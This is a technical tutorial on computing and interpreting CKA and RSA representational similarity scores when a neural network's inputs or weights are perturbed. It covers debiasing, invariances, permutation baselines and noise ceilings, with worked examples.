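# How to read CKA and RSA scores when a neural network has been perturbed

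## What CKA and RSA compare, and how they are computed

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar two sets of neural activity are. Both start from the responses of a network, artificial or biological, to a list of inputs. They compare which pairs of inputs produce similar activity and which do not, rather than comparing individual units. RSA comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to compare brain recordings with one another and with computational models. CKA comes from earlier work on kernel functions in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it to the analysis of deep networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), where they used it to match the layers of separately trained networks.

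Researchers also apply both methods to a single network before and after a change. They record a layer's activity, then add noise to the inputs, fine-tune the weights or remove part of the network, and record the layer again. They report one score comparing the two recordings, where 1 means no change. The names CKA and RSA each cover several formulas, and the same change in activity can yield quite different scores depending on which formula is used.

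### The activation matrix and the two designs

An activation matrix is a table of one layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, recording a layer of 2,048 units for 500 photographs gives an activation matrix X with 500 rows and 2,048 columns. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each image, and a language model produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). To get a single row per input, the researcher has to flatten the grid, average over positions or pick one token.

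A perturbation is a deliberate or incidental change to a network's inputs, weights or activations. To study its effect, CKA and RSA compare a clean activation matrix (X) with a perturbed one (Y). The matrices must have the same number of rows, and row i must represent the same input in both, because both methods compare the relation between inputs i and j in X with their relation in Y. The number of columns can differ.

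A researcher can produce X and Y in two ways. One is to send changed inputs through the same network, so row i of Y comes from the altered version of the input behind row i of X. The other is to send the same inputs through a changed network. This second design includes interventions on activations, such as holding a unit at zero while the network runs, because the inputs stay the same.

| Design | Kind of perturbation | Example |
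|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same network | Input noise | Adding random values to every pixel of a photograph |
| Changed inputs, same network | Adversarial input | Adjusting pixels by amounts too small to notice, so that a classifier takes a cat for a truck |
| Changed inputs, same network | Counterfactual text | Swapping "approved" for "rejected" in a sentence and leaving the rest alone |
| Same inputs, changed network | Fine-tuning | Training a general language model further on legal contracts |
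| Same inputs, changed network | Unlearning | Training a model further so that it can no longer recite a particular book |
| Same inputs, changed network | Forgetting | Teaching an image classifier ten new classes, after which it confuses the old ones |
| Same inputs, changed network | Ablation | Removing a block of layers, or holding one unit at zero |

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applies CKA in the changed-network design, comparing versions of one network with different parameters. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) ablated trained residual networks (image classifiers whose blocks each add a correction to a running signal) by deleting blocks one at a time. They measured the damage by accuracy rather than a similarity score.

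### Gram matrices and dissimilarity matrices

CKA and RSA each turn X and Y into square tables with one row and one column per input, then compare the tables. The tables have a row and column for each input rather than each unit, so their size doesn't depend on the number of units.

Each entry kᵢⱼ of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is an inner product, the sum over all units of the activation for input i times the activation for input j. It is large when the two inputs drive the same units strongly in the same direction. CKA uses the centered Gram matrix, which is computed the same way after subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs.

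The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds distances instead. It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so n inputs give n(n−1)/2 distinct entries, which is 6 for 4 inputs and 124,750 for 500. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, present the RDM as a generalisation of linear decoding. A linear decoder uses one projection of the points, whereas the full set of distances captures the information available in any linear projection. They add the condition that some transform has first made the noise equal in all directions. Raw distances from a network layer do not generally meet this condition.

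For Euclidean distance the two tables are closely related:

dᵢⱼ² = kᵢᵢ + kⱼⱼ − 2kᵢⱼ

The Gram matrix therefore determines the RDM, and the RDM determines the centered Gram matrix. With Euclidean distances, CKA and RSA start from the same information but differ in how they compare the matrices.

### Standard CKA

Standard CKA is the cosine between the two centered Gram matrices. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each matrix:

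CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here K and L are the centered Gram matrices of X and Y, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The right-hand form applies only after the column means have been subtracted from X and Y. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also describes CKA as a measure of the angle between two Gram matrices.

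Many papers write the numerator as HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. In that notation CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L). HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, and the division removes this dependence.

The numerator can be computed by summing agreement between pairs of inputs, as on the left, or by summing the squared inner product of every unit in X with every unit in Y, as on the right. Both give the same result, so a researcher with 50,000 inputs and 512 units can work with 512-by-512 matrices and never build the Gram matrices. Standard CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and it cannot be negative because the right-hand numerator is a sum of squares.

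The method described so far is linear CKA. CKA can also use other kernels, which are functions that replace the inner product. Kornblith and colleagues tried the radial basis function kernel, which gives more weight to small distances as its bandwidth narrows. They found similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments and used linear CKA by default. Most later work has done the same.

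A third way of writing the formula shows which parts of the activity count most. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K and uᵢ the matching unit-length eigenvectors, which are the principal components of the clean activity, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for L. Then, as Kornblith and colleagues show,

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Each pair of components contributes its squared overlap to CKA, weighted by the product of the two variances. When one component on each side holds nearly all the variance, CKA is approximately the squared overlap of those two components. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of consecutive layers with CKA close to 1 in very wide or very deep image classifiers. The pattern nearly vanished when they removed the first principal component from the activations.

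### Debiased CKA

Standard CKA scores are too high when there are few inputs and many units. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which hold each input's similarity to itself. These entries are positive whatever the network has learned, and they are large when there are many units, so two unrelated Gram matrices look similar simply because both have large diagonals. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies these self-similarity terms as what the corrected HSIC estimator subtracts.

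To compute debiased CKA, set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and re-center what is left. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the re-centering formula. Every entry off the diagonal becomes

k̃ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n−2) − rⱼ/(n−2) + t/((n−1)(n−2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two tables that result. It needs at least four inputs, since with three the re-centering wipes out every entry. Its range is −1 to 1, and scores for unrelated data scatter around 0, so a negative value is possible and need not signal an error.

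The corrected estimator of HSIC is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true value. CKA computed with this estimator is called "debiased" rather than "unbiased" because it is a ratio built from three such estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not necessarily unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states the stronger result that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

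The correction also makes it possible to compute the score in batches. Nguyen and colleagues could not hold the activations of a whole test set in memory, so they estimated the three HSIC terms on batches of 256 inputs, averaged each term over ten passes through the data, and only then divided. The batch size affects the result with the standard estimator but not with the unbiased one.

Published papers often don't state which version of CKA they used. Murphy and colleagues note that papers kept using the standard version years after the debiased one was available, and that several studies aligning networks with brain data do not specify that they used the debiased version. When a paper reports "CKA = 0.8" without naming the version, a reader should first look for the number of inputs and units.

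### RSA and the choices inside it

An RSA score is the correlation between two RDMs. The researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each RDM as a long vector, d(X) for the clean condition and d(Y) for the perturbed one, and correlates the two:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(X), d(Y))

This leaves open how to measure the distance between two rows and how to compare the two lists of distances. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, therefore treat RSA as a framework with an inner similarity function for comparing rows and an outer one for comparing the lists. The original proposal used Pearson correlation for the inner function and Spearman correlation for the outer one.

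For the inner choice, Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, and some papers use its square. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, taken across units, so it depends only on the pattern of activity over units. If one input makes every unit twice as active as another input does, the correlation distance between them is 0, but the Euclidean distance may be large. Perturbations that mainly scale the activity up or down for some inputs will therefore look serious under Euclidean distance and trivial under correlation distance.

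*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) bases the choice of how to compare two sets of distances on what the distances are supposed to mean. Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Pearson correlation uses their relative spacing, so it doesn't change if all the distances in a set are multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same constant. Cosine similarity ignores only the common factor, so it also depends on where the zero point of the distances is.

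The zero point matters when a perturbation adds noise. Suppose the noise is independent, with variance σ² in each of p units. Every squared Euclidean distance in Y then grows by 2pσ² on average. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change a Pearson comparison, but it does change a cosine comparison. Diedrichsen and colleagues stress that the Pearson comparison is unaffected only if the noise is equally strong for all inputs. If some inputs get more noise, the distances that involve them grow more than the others, and the Pearson score falls or rises.

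RSA scores range from −1 to 1 when computed with Pearson or Spearman correlation. With cosine similarity on ordinary distances, they range from 0 to 1 because those distances are never negative.

### How CKA and RSA are related

CKA is a form of RSA with particular settings. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove this starting from the fact that the entries of an RDM are not independent measurements. The distances between inputs 1 and 2 and between inputs 1 and 3 both depend on input 1, so noise in that input's row affects both. If all rows carry equal, independent noise and the true distances are zero, two distances that share an input have a correlation of 0.25, and two that share none are uncorrelated. An ordinary cosine or Pearson comparison treats all the distances as independent.

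Their remedy is whitening, a linear transformation after which the errors are uncorrelated and equal in size. Let V be a table with one row and one column per pair of inputs, containing 4 on the diagonal, 1 where two pairs share an input and 0 elsewhere. The whitened cosine between two lists of squared distances is

d(X)ᵀ V⁻¹ d(Y) / √( d(X)ᵀ V⁻¹ d(X) · d(Y)ᵀ V⁻¹ d(Y) )

For plain squared Euclidean distances this quantity equals linear CKA exactly.

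Whitening mostly takes weight away from the average distance. With 40 inputs, the direction in which all distances rise and fall together has 40 times the variance of most other directions, and whitening shrinks its influence to match. Even so, the average stays in the comparison, and in Pearson RSA it does not. This is one reason CKA values tend to lie above RSA values. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that whitened cosine scores run well above RDM correlations and often come close to 1 for most models. (Their own preferred score replaces the plain distances with cross-validated ones, which require repeated measurements of each input.)

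A typical RSA score thus differs from CKA in using distances instead of squared distances, a correlation instead of a cosine, and no whitening.

### What the scores ignore

Each score stays exactly the same under certain changes to the activations. The table lists how changes applied to the whole perturbed matrix Y affect each score.

| Change to Y | CKA, standard or debiased | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, correlation distance |
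|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotating or reflecting the activation space | No effect | No effect | Score can change |
| Flipping the sign of every activation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same vector to every row | No effect | No effect | Score can change |
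| Multiplying each row by its own positive number | Score can change | Score can change | No effect |
| Stretching one direction of the activation space | Score can change | Score can change | Score can change |

In the correlation-distance column, adding the same vector to every row leaves the distances unchanged only if the vector has the same value for every unit. The literature is loose about this condition. Klabunde and colleagues, for example, write that correlation makes RSA invariant to translations, which they define as adding a constant vector to every row. But the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, and adding (0, 0, 3) to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a correlation of 0.79. The correlation distance drops from 1.5 to 0.21, although the two inputs are exactly as far apart as before. A perturbation that raises one unit by the same amount for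 all inputs can therefore lower a correlation-distance RSA score without changing how the inputs differ.

Rotation has a similar effect. One rotation maps the original two rows to (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. The angle between them is still 90 degrees, but their correlation changes from −0.5 to 0. Murphy and colleagues describe sensitivity to rotation as the main practical difference between RSA and CKA, and attribute it to RSA's use of correlation or cosine distances. Strictly speaking, only correlation distance is sensitive to rotation, because rotations preserve Euclidean distances and cosines.

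The clearest case is a sign flip, Y = −X, in which every activation in the layer changes sign. The inner product of any two rows stays the same, because (−xᵢ)·(−xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ. Their Euclidean distance and correlation also stay the same. Standard CKA, debiased CKA and every version of RSA therefore give a score of 1. But a later layer that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of these activations is positive, and "no" when it is negative, now gives the opposite output for every input.

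Ignoring such changes is reasonable for the purpose behind these measures. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) observes that the order of the units in a network is arbitrary, so two networks that differ only in that order should count as identical. This argument fits networks trained separately, but it fits a perturbation study less well because unit 17 in the perturbed run is normally the same unit as in the clean run. In the changed-inputs design, the next layer also applies exactly the same weights to that unit's output. CKA and RSA ignore this correspondence between units, even though the researcher knows it.

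### Why not ignore every invertible linear map?

A similarity measure could also ignore stretching. An invertible linear map multiplies the activations by a matrix A that has an inverse, so it can stretch some directions and squeeze others as well as rotate. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring all such maps, because a following linear layer can undo A by multiplying its own weights by the inverse, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units on each side that correlate best, gives the same score after any such map.

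Kornblith and colleagues rejected invariance to invertible linear maps, first on mathematical grounds. If there are at least as many units as inputs, and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, then some invertible A turns X into Y exactly. An index that ignores invertible maps therefore gives X and Y the same score against any third matrix. With 500 photographs and 2,048 units, a well-trained network and a randomly initialised one would generally score as perfectly similar. Such an index can distinguish representations only when there are more inputs than units, and for some convolutional layers that would take more inputs than the training set contains.

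They also argued that the scale of a direction carries meaning. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, so stretching affects training. Networks with different random starts develop similar large principal components. Distances between activations are also useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one picture to another. An index that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their tiny ones.

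A sanity check by Kornblith and colleagues persuaded many people of CKA's value. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of CCA. The gap was specific to these convolutional networks. On transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every index did reasonably well, and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

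The mathematical objection applies fully to perturbation studies, because they often use a few hundred inputs and thousands of units. The sanity check applies only partly, since matching layers across separately trained networks is a different task from judging damage to one network. Raghu's point also retains some validity. If the question is whether information survives in the layer, rather than whether the layer's geometry is preserved, an invertible stretch is harmless in principle, but it will still lower the CKA score.

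### One change, several scores

An example with one unit and four inputs is small enough to check on paper. The unit responds (−2, −1, 1, 2) before the perturbation and (−2, −1, 1, 6) after it, so only the fourth response changes.

CKA is computed after subtracting the mean from each set of responses. The clean responses have mean 0, so they don't change. The perturbed ones have mean 1 and become (−3, −2, 0, 5). The inner product of the two sets is 6 + 2 + 0 + 10 = 18, and their sums of squares are 10 and 38. With a single unit on each side, CKA reduces to the squared correlation, 18² / (10 × 38) = 324/380, or about 0.85. The correlation is 0.92, and squaring it removes its sign, so the perturbed responses with their signs flipped, (2, 1, −1, −6), would also score 0.85.

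RSA compares the distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, which are (1, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1) before and (1, 3, 8, 2, 7, 5) after. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is about 0.67. The Spearman correlation is about 0.71, and most of its shortfall from 1 comes from the pair 3–4, which goes from tied for the smallest distance to the third largest. Correlation distance is undefined here because it compares patterns across units, and this example has only one unit.

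| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard CKA | 0.85 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.99 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.67 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.71 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, cosine | 0.92 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.76 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, cosine | 0.90 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, whitened cosine | 0.85 |

The last row has the same value as standard CKA, as Diedrichsen and colleagues proved it must. The debiased figure can't be trusted as an estimate, because with four inputs the re-centered table has only two free values. It does show how much two scores called CKA can differ.

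All eight scores describe the same event, so scores from different measures cannot be compared. If one study reports a CKA of 0.85 after fine-tuning and another reports an RSA score of 0.67 after unlearning, those scores don't show which procedure changed its network more. There is no conversion table, because the gap between measures depends on the data. Different measures can even rank the same items differently. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) computes several scores on the same brain and model data. Across brain regions, Pearson and Spearman RSA correlate at 0.99. CKA and Pearson RSA correlate at 0.91, but CKA rates a region involved in object recognition higher than Pearson RSA does, and the early visual areas lower.

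### Three companion measures

Researchers often report other measures beside CKA and RSA, and three of them are particularly useful after a perturbation.

Procrustes distance is the distance between two centered activation matrices after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. In the example it is √12, about 3.5. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same size. Unlike CKA and RSA, it satisfies the triangle inequality, as Williams and colleagues show, so two matrices that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other.

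Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in the clean and perturbed conditions. Klabunde and colleagues define this share as the number of neighbours found in both conditions divided by the number found in either. With k = 1 and Euclidean distance, the example scores 0.75 because only the third input's nearest neighbour changes.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the rows of an activation matrix to predict a label. Its accuracy on fresh inputs measures how much of that label a linear readout can recover. In the example, a threshold at zero separates the first two inputs from the last two both before and after the perturbation, regardless of the similarity scores. Kornblith and colleagues used probes to check a CKA finding that, in a network with every layer repeated eight times, more than half of the layers were very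 similar to the last one. Consistent with this, probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

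## Setting the zero point and the ceiling of a score

A CKA score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same calculation gives for unrelated data and what it gives when nothing of interest has changed. Both values vary; for example, two tables of random numbers can score above 0.9 on standard CKA, and a change that leaves all of a network's outputs the same can lower an RSA score to 0.84.

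### Why unrelated data score above zero

Suppose X and Y hold independent, normally distributed random numbers with variance 1, for N inputs and P units each. The numerator of standard CKA adds up the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. Each inner product averages zero, but its square averages N, so the P² pairs of units bring the numerator to about NP². In the denominator, each unit's inner product with itself has an average square of N² + 2N, and each of the P(P − 1) pairs of different units again contributes N. That makes NP(N + P + 1), and the ratio is

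CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For matrices of different widths, Murphy and colleagues give the geometric mean of P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) and P₂/(P₂ + N + 1), a formula that Smilde and colleagues derived in 2008.

| Inputs (N) | Units (P) | Standard CKA of two random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 4,096 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 0.98 |

Simulation agrees with the last row. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated random matrices of that size and measured 0.976 with standard CKA and 0.001 with debiased CKA. They chose that size because a published method for detecting whether one language model derives from another computes standard CKA on 200 inputs.

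The formula assumes isotropic data, meaning that the variance is the same in every direction of the activation space. Real activations concentrate most of their variance in a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry the variance: it is the squared sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, divided by the sum of their squares. If a researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that the inputs no longer match, and averages standard CKA over all possible orders, the result is exactly

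mean shuffled CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (N − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the recorded activations. This follows from the definition of CKA. Shuffling leaves the size of both Gram matrices unchanged, and on average each diagonal entry of K meets the mean diagonal entry of L, and each off-diagonal entry meets the mean off-diagonal one.

For 1,000 inputs and 768 isotropic units, the participation ratio is about 434, which reproduces the 0.43 in the table. If the same layer had a participation ratio of 20, unrelated data would score only 0.02. The random-matrix formula can therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty, so a researcher has to measure the baseline on the activations being compared.

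The perturbation itself can also move the baseline. With 500 inputs, 4,096 units and a clean participation ratio of 20, two unrelated clean recordings score 0.04 on average. If the perturbation replaces the layer's activity with isotropic noise, the participation ratio of Y rises to about 445 and the expected score rises to 0.19, although none of the clean activity is left. The appendix of *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise lowers the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to at most about √(k/N), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean one. With k = 20 and N = 500, this bound is 0.2, close to the 0.19 above.

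### Random and shuffled brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula, standard CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, and it did rise steeply with the number of columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

The next test used recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. Three people had viewed 720 of the images in an fMRI scanner, and three had viewed 1,854 during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field. The same images went through two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the visual system. Each comparison had three versions: one with the true recordings, one with the same recordings but their rows shuffled, and one with random numbers in an array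 of the same shape.

Standard CKA gave high scores even when random numbers were compared with the networks. True fMRI recordings scored only slightly above shuffled ones, and true MEG recordings scored no higher than shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It was small but positive for true fMRI data, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. It showed no similarity between the MEG data and the networks, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing might change that.

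Brain regions also differ in size, from 60 voxels (the small volumes a scanner measures) in one person's face area to 1,104 in another's primary visual cortex. For isotropic data and 720 images, that difference alone would multiply the baseline by 2.8, so ranking regions by standard CKA could largely rank them by size. The layers of a convolutional network also differ in width.

Shuffled recordings behaved differently from random numbers of the same shape. The paper suggests that standard CKA responds to some general pattern in brain activity, but a simpler explanation is that real recordings have a lower participation ratio. They vary along fewer directions than independent random numbers do, so their baseline differs. Giving the random numbers each voxel's own mean and spread made no difference in the paper's tests, which is consistent with this explanation because independent voxels still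 vary along many directions.

### The permutation null

Shuffling rows gives a zero point for any similarity measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns it into a procedure with a threshold and a rescaled score. The researcher computes the score for the correctly paired rows, then shuffles the rows of Y and recomputes it, 200 times in the paper's experiments. The 200 shuffled scores are the permutation null. With the true score added, there are 201 values to sort, and for a 5% error rate the threshold τ is the 191st from the bottom. The p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one, plus 1, divided by 201. The calibrated score is

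(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

so that 1 still means a perfect match. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.82 if the threshold is 0.43, and 0.09 if the threshold is 0.89.

For CKA, shuffling gives nearly the same result as the analytical correction. Debiased CKA, like RSA with Pearson or Spearman correlation, averages exactly zero over all shuffles, so shuffles are needed only to measure how far chance scores spread around zero. Other measures keep a positive baseline. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that both conditions have in common. Its baseline is k/(N − 1) for N inputs, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and doesn't depend on the number of units.

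In RSA, the researcher must shuffle the inputs, which reorders the rows and columns of the RDM together. Shuffling the individual distances is a mistake because it treats them as independent measurements, although with 500 inputs each input affects 499 distances. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, avoids shuffling distances because doing so destroys the structure of the matrix and makes the null implausibly easy to beat.

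Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that without a true relation any pairing would be as likely as any other. Frames from one video or sentences from one document break this assumption, so the shuffles should be restricted to respect those groups. Shuffling only within classes also shows what a layer would score if it preserved only the class of each input.

We can check all of this on the earlier example, in which one unit's responses to four inputs went from (−2, −1, 1, 2) to (−2, −1, 1, 6) and standard CKA was 0.85. A single unit has a participation ratio of 1, so CKA averages 1/3, or 0.33, over the 24 possible orders of the inputs. Two orders reach 0.85, the true one and its reverse, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.08. No perturbation could give a lower p-value with these four inputs. If the first two inputs form one class and the last two another, the four orders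 in which inputs are shuffled only within their class average 0.61.

### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers who compare two different networks often don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 scores, and the highest of many chance scores lies well above their average. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper networks still get higher top scores by chance because there are more layers to choose from.

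Calibrating each pair of layers separately does not remove this advantage, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows with synthetic networks of 2 to 128 layers. Because the reported score is the maximum over all pairs, the calibration has to take a maximum too. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering to all layers of one network, recomputes the score for every pair and keeps the highest. These highest scores form the null distribution for the reported maximum.

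A perturbation study normally compares each layer with itself, so it doesn't search for the best-matching layer. But reporting only the layer with the largest drop selects for a low score. The lowest of 32 scores will look bad even if the perturbation affected all layers equally, so the researcher should also pick the lowest layer in every control run.

Calibrating scores for both width and depth weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* re-examined this with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a model pair's linear CKA score and its language model's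 capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the calibration but dispute part of the conclusion. Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of N − 1 links that joins all N inputs with the least total length. The upward trend in this measure also survived calibration. The trend flattened at both the local and global scales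 when they also required neighbour distances or the lengths of shared links to agree. Their result suggests that agreement on distances is the fragile part. This is a reason for perturbation studies to report neighbour overlap alongside CKA, which depends on distances.

### Why a perturbed network passes the permutation test

A permutation null tests whether X and Y are related at all. This is useful when comparing a brain with a computer model, since the two may have nothing in common. There is rarely any doubt that a network and a perturbed copy of itself are related, because the copy has the same or nearly the same weights and receives the same or nearly the same inputs.

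The test is also very sensitive. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) shuffled the pairing between inputs for three image classifiers, using 2,048 images. Debiased CKA never exceeded 0.0006. A perturbed layer with a score of 0.05 would therefore be far above chance, even though it had lost nearly all of its original geometry. Readers can infer almost nothing about the damage from a p-value of 0.005 for a clean and a perturbed layer.

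Unrelated networks can also have high CKA scores. Tang and colleagues used 200 questions to compare seven pretrained language models, none derived from another. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69, compared with an average of 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions at one layer. These related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65, but the two groups overlapped. The base model Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 against its own tuned version and 0.685 against an unrelated model.

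At this layer and on these inputs, the base model is at least as similar to Qwen2.5-7b (0.685), a larger model from which it does not derive, as it is to its tuned version (0.674). The 0.674 therefore does not mean that two thirds of the representation survived the tuning. Debiased CKA corrects the finite-sample bias, but a score of zero still means unrelated data, and two networks that read the same text produce related data.

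### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Part of the resemblance between networks comes from the inputs. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and a first layer with almost any weights will give them similar activations. The effect can be large. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, then compared their first layers on 20 images. The CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet-18 and its fine-tuned version.

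Their remedy is to remove the input similarity by regression. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. The adjusted Gram matrix of a layer is K − αK₀, with α chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. The researcher adjusts L in the same way and compares the remainders. CKA also requires discarding negative eigenvalues, since the remainder may no longer be a valid Gram matrix. After adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

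Cui and colleagues used the standard estimator on only twenty images, so finite-sample bias may account for some of the 0.99. Their larger experiment on the CIFAR-10 test images is better evidence. They used 50 pairs of random networks as a null and counted how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored above its 95% interval. Averaged over the network's blocks, CKA detected 24% of the trained pairs before adjustment and 50% after, while RSA detected 2% before and 25% after. In the third and fourth blocks, CKA detected none of the pairs before adjustment and all of them after. In the last four blocks, neither measure detected any pairs, with or without adjustment. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the different classes in the two training sets.

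The part of the score that comes from shared inputs seems to shrink with depth. In Armenta's classifiers, the layer just before the output scored between 0.01 and 0.06 when he compared a trained network with an untrained one. In a study of fine-tuning or unlearning, a high score in the first few layers may therefore reflect little more than the use of the same images for both networks.

Whether to regress out the input similarity depends on the question. If a layer's job is to pass the input on faithfully, the input similarity is part of what the perturbation could have destroyed, and regression would hide that loss. Regression also assumes that the input similarity contributes linearly to the layer's similarity. A simpler check is to also report the clean layer's scores against the raw inputs and against the same layer with random weights. When the perturbation changes the inputs, a third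 score should compare the clean inputs with the perturbed ones. For example, a first-layer score of 0.98 is not evidence of robustness if faint pixel noise leaves the score between clean and perturbed inputs at 0.99.

### Measuring the ceiling

The ceiling is the score that two measurements reach when nothing of interest has changed. For brain recordings it lies below 1 because the same image never produces exactly the same response twice. Researchers estimate it from repeated trials. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for four common estimators and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. When the ceiling is underestimated, the perturbed score lies closer to it, so the perturbation looks milder than it is.

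A trained network without random components gives the same activations every time, so a plain repeat scores 1 and tells the researcher nothing. The repeat has to include the variation that the study regards as harmless:

| Perturbation | A repeat that can serve as the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | The same number of further training steps on the original kind of data |
| Unlearning one book | The same procedure with two random seeds, scored against each other |
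| Counterfactual text | Paraphrases that keep the meaning |
| Generated text | Two samples from the unperturbed model |

The second row measures how reproducible the perturbed state is, which is slightly different from what the other rows measure. A low value would mean that a single unlearning run is a poor basis for any conclusion.

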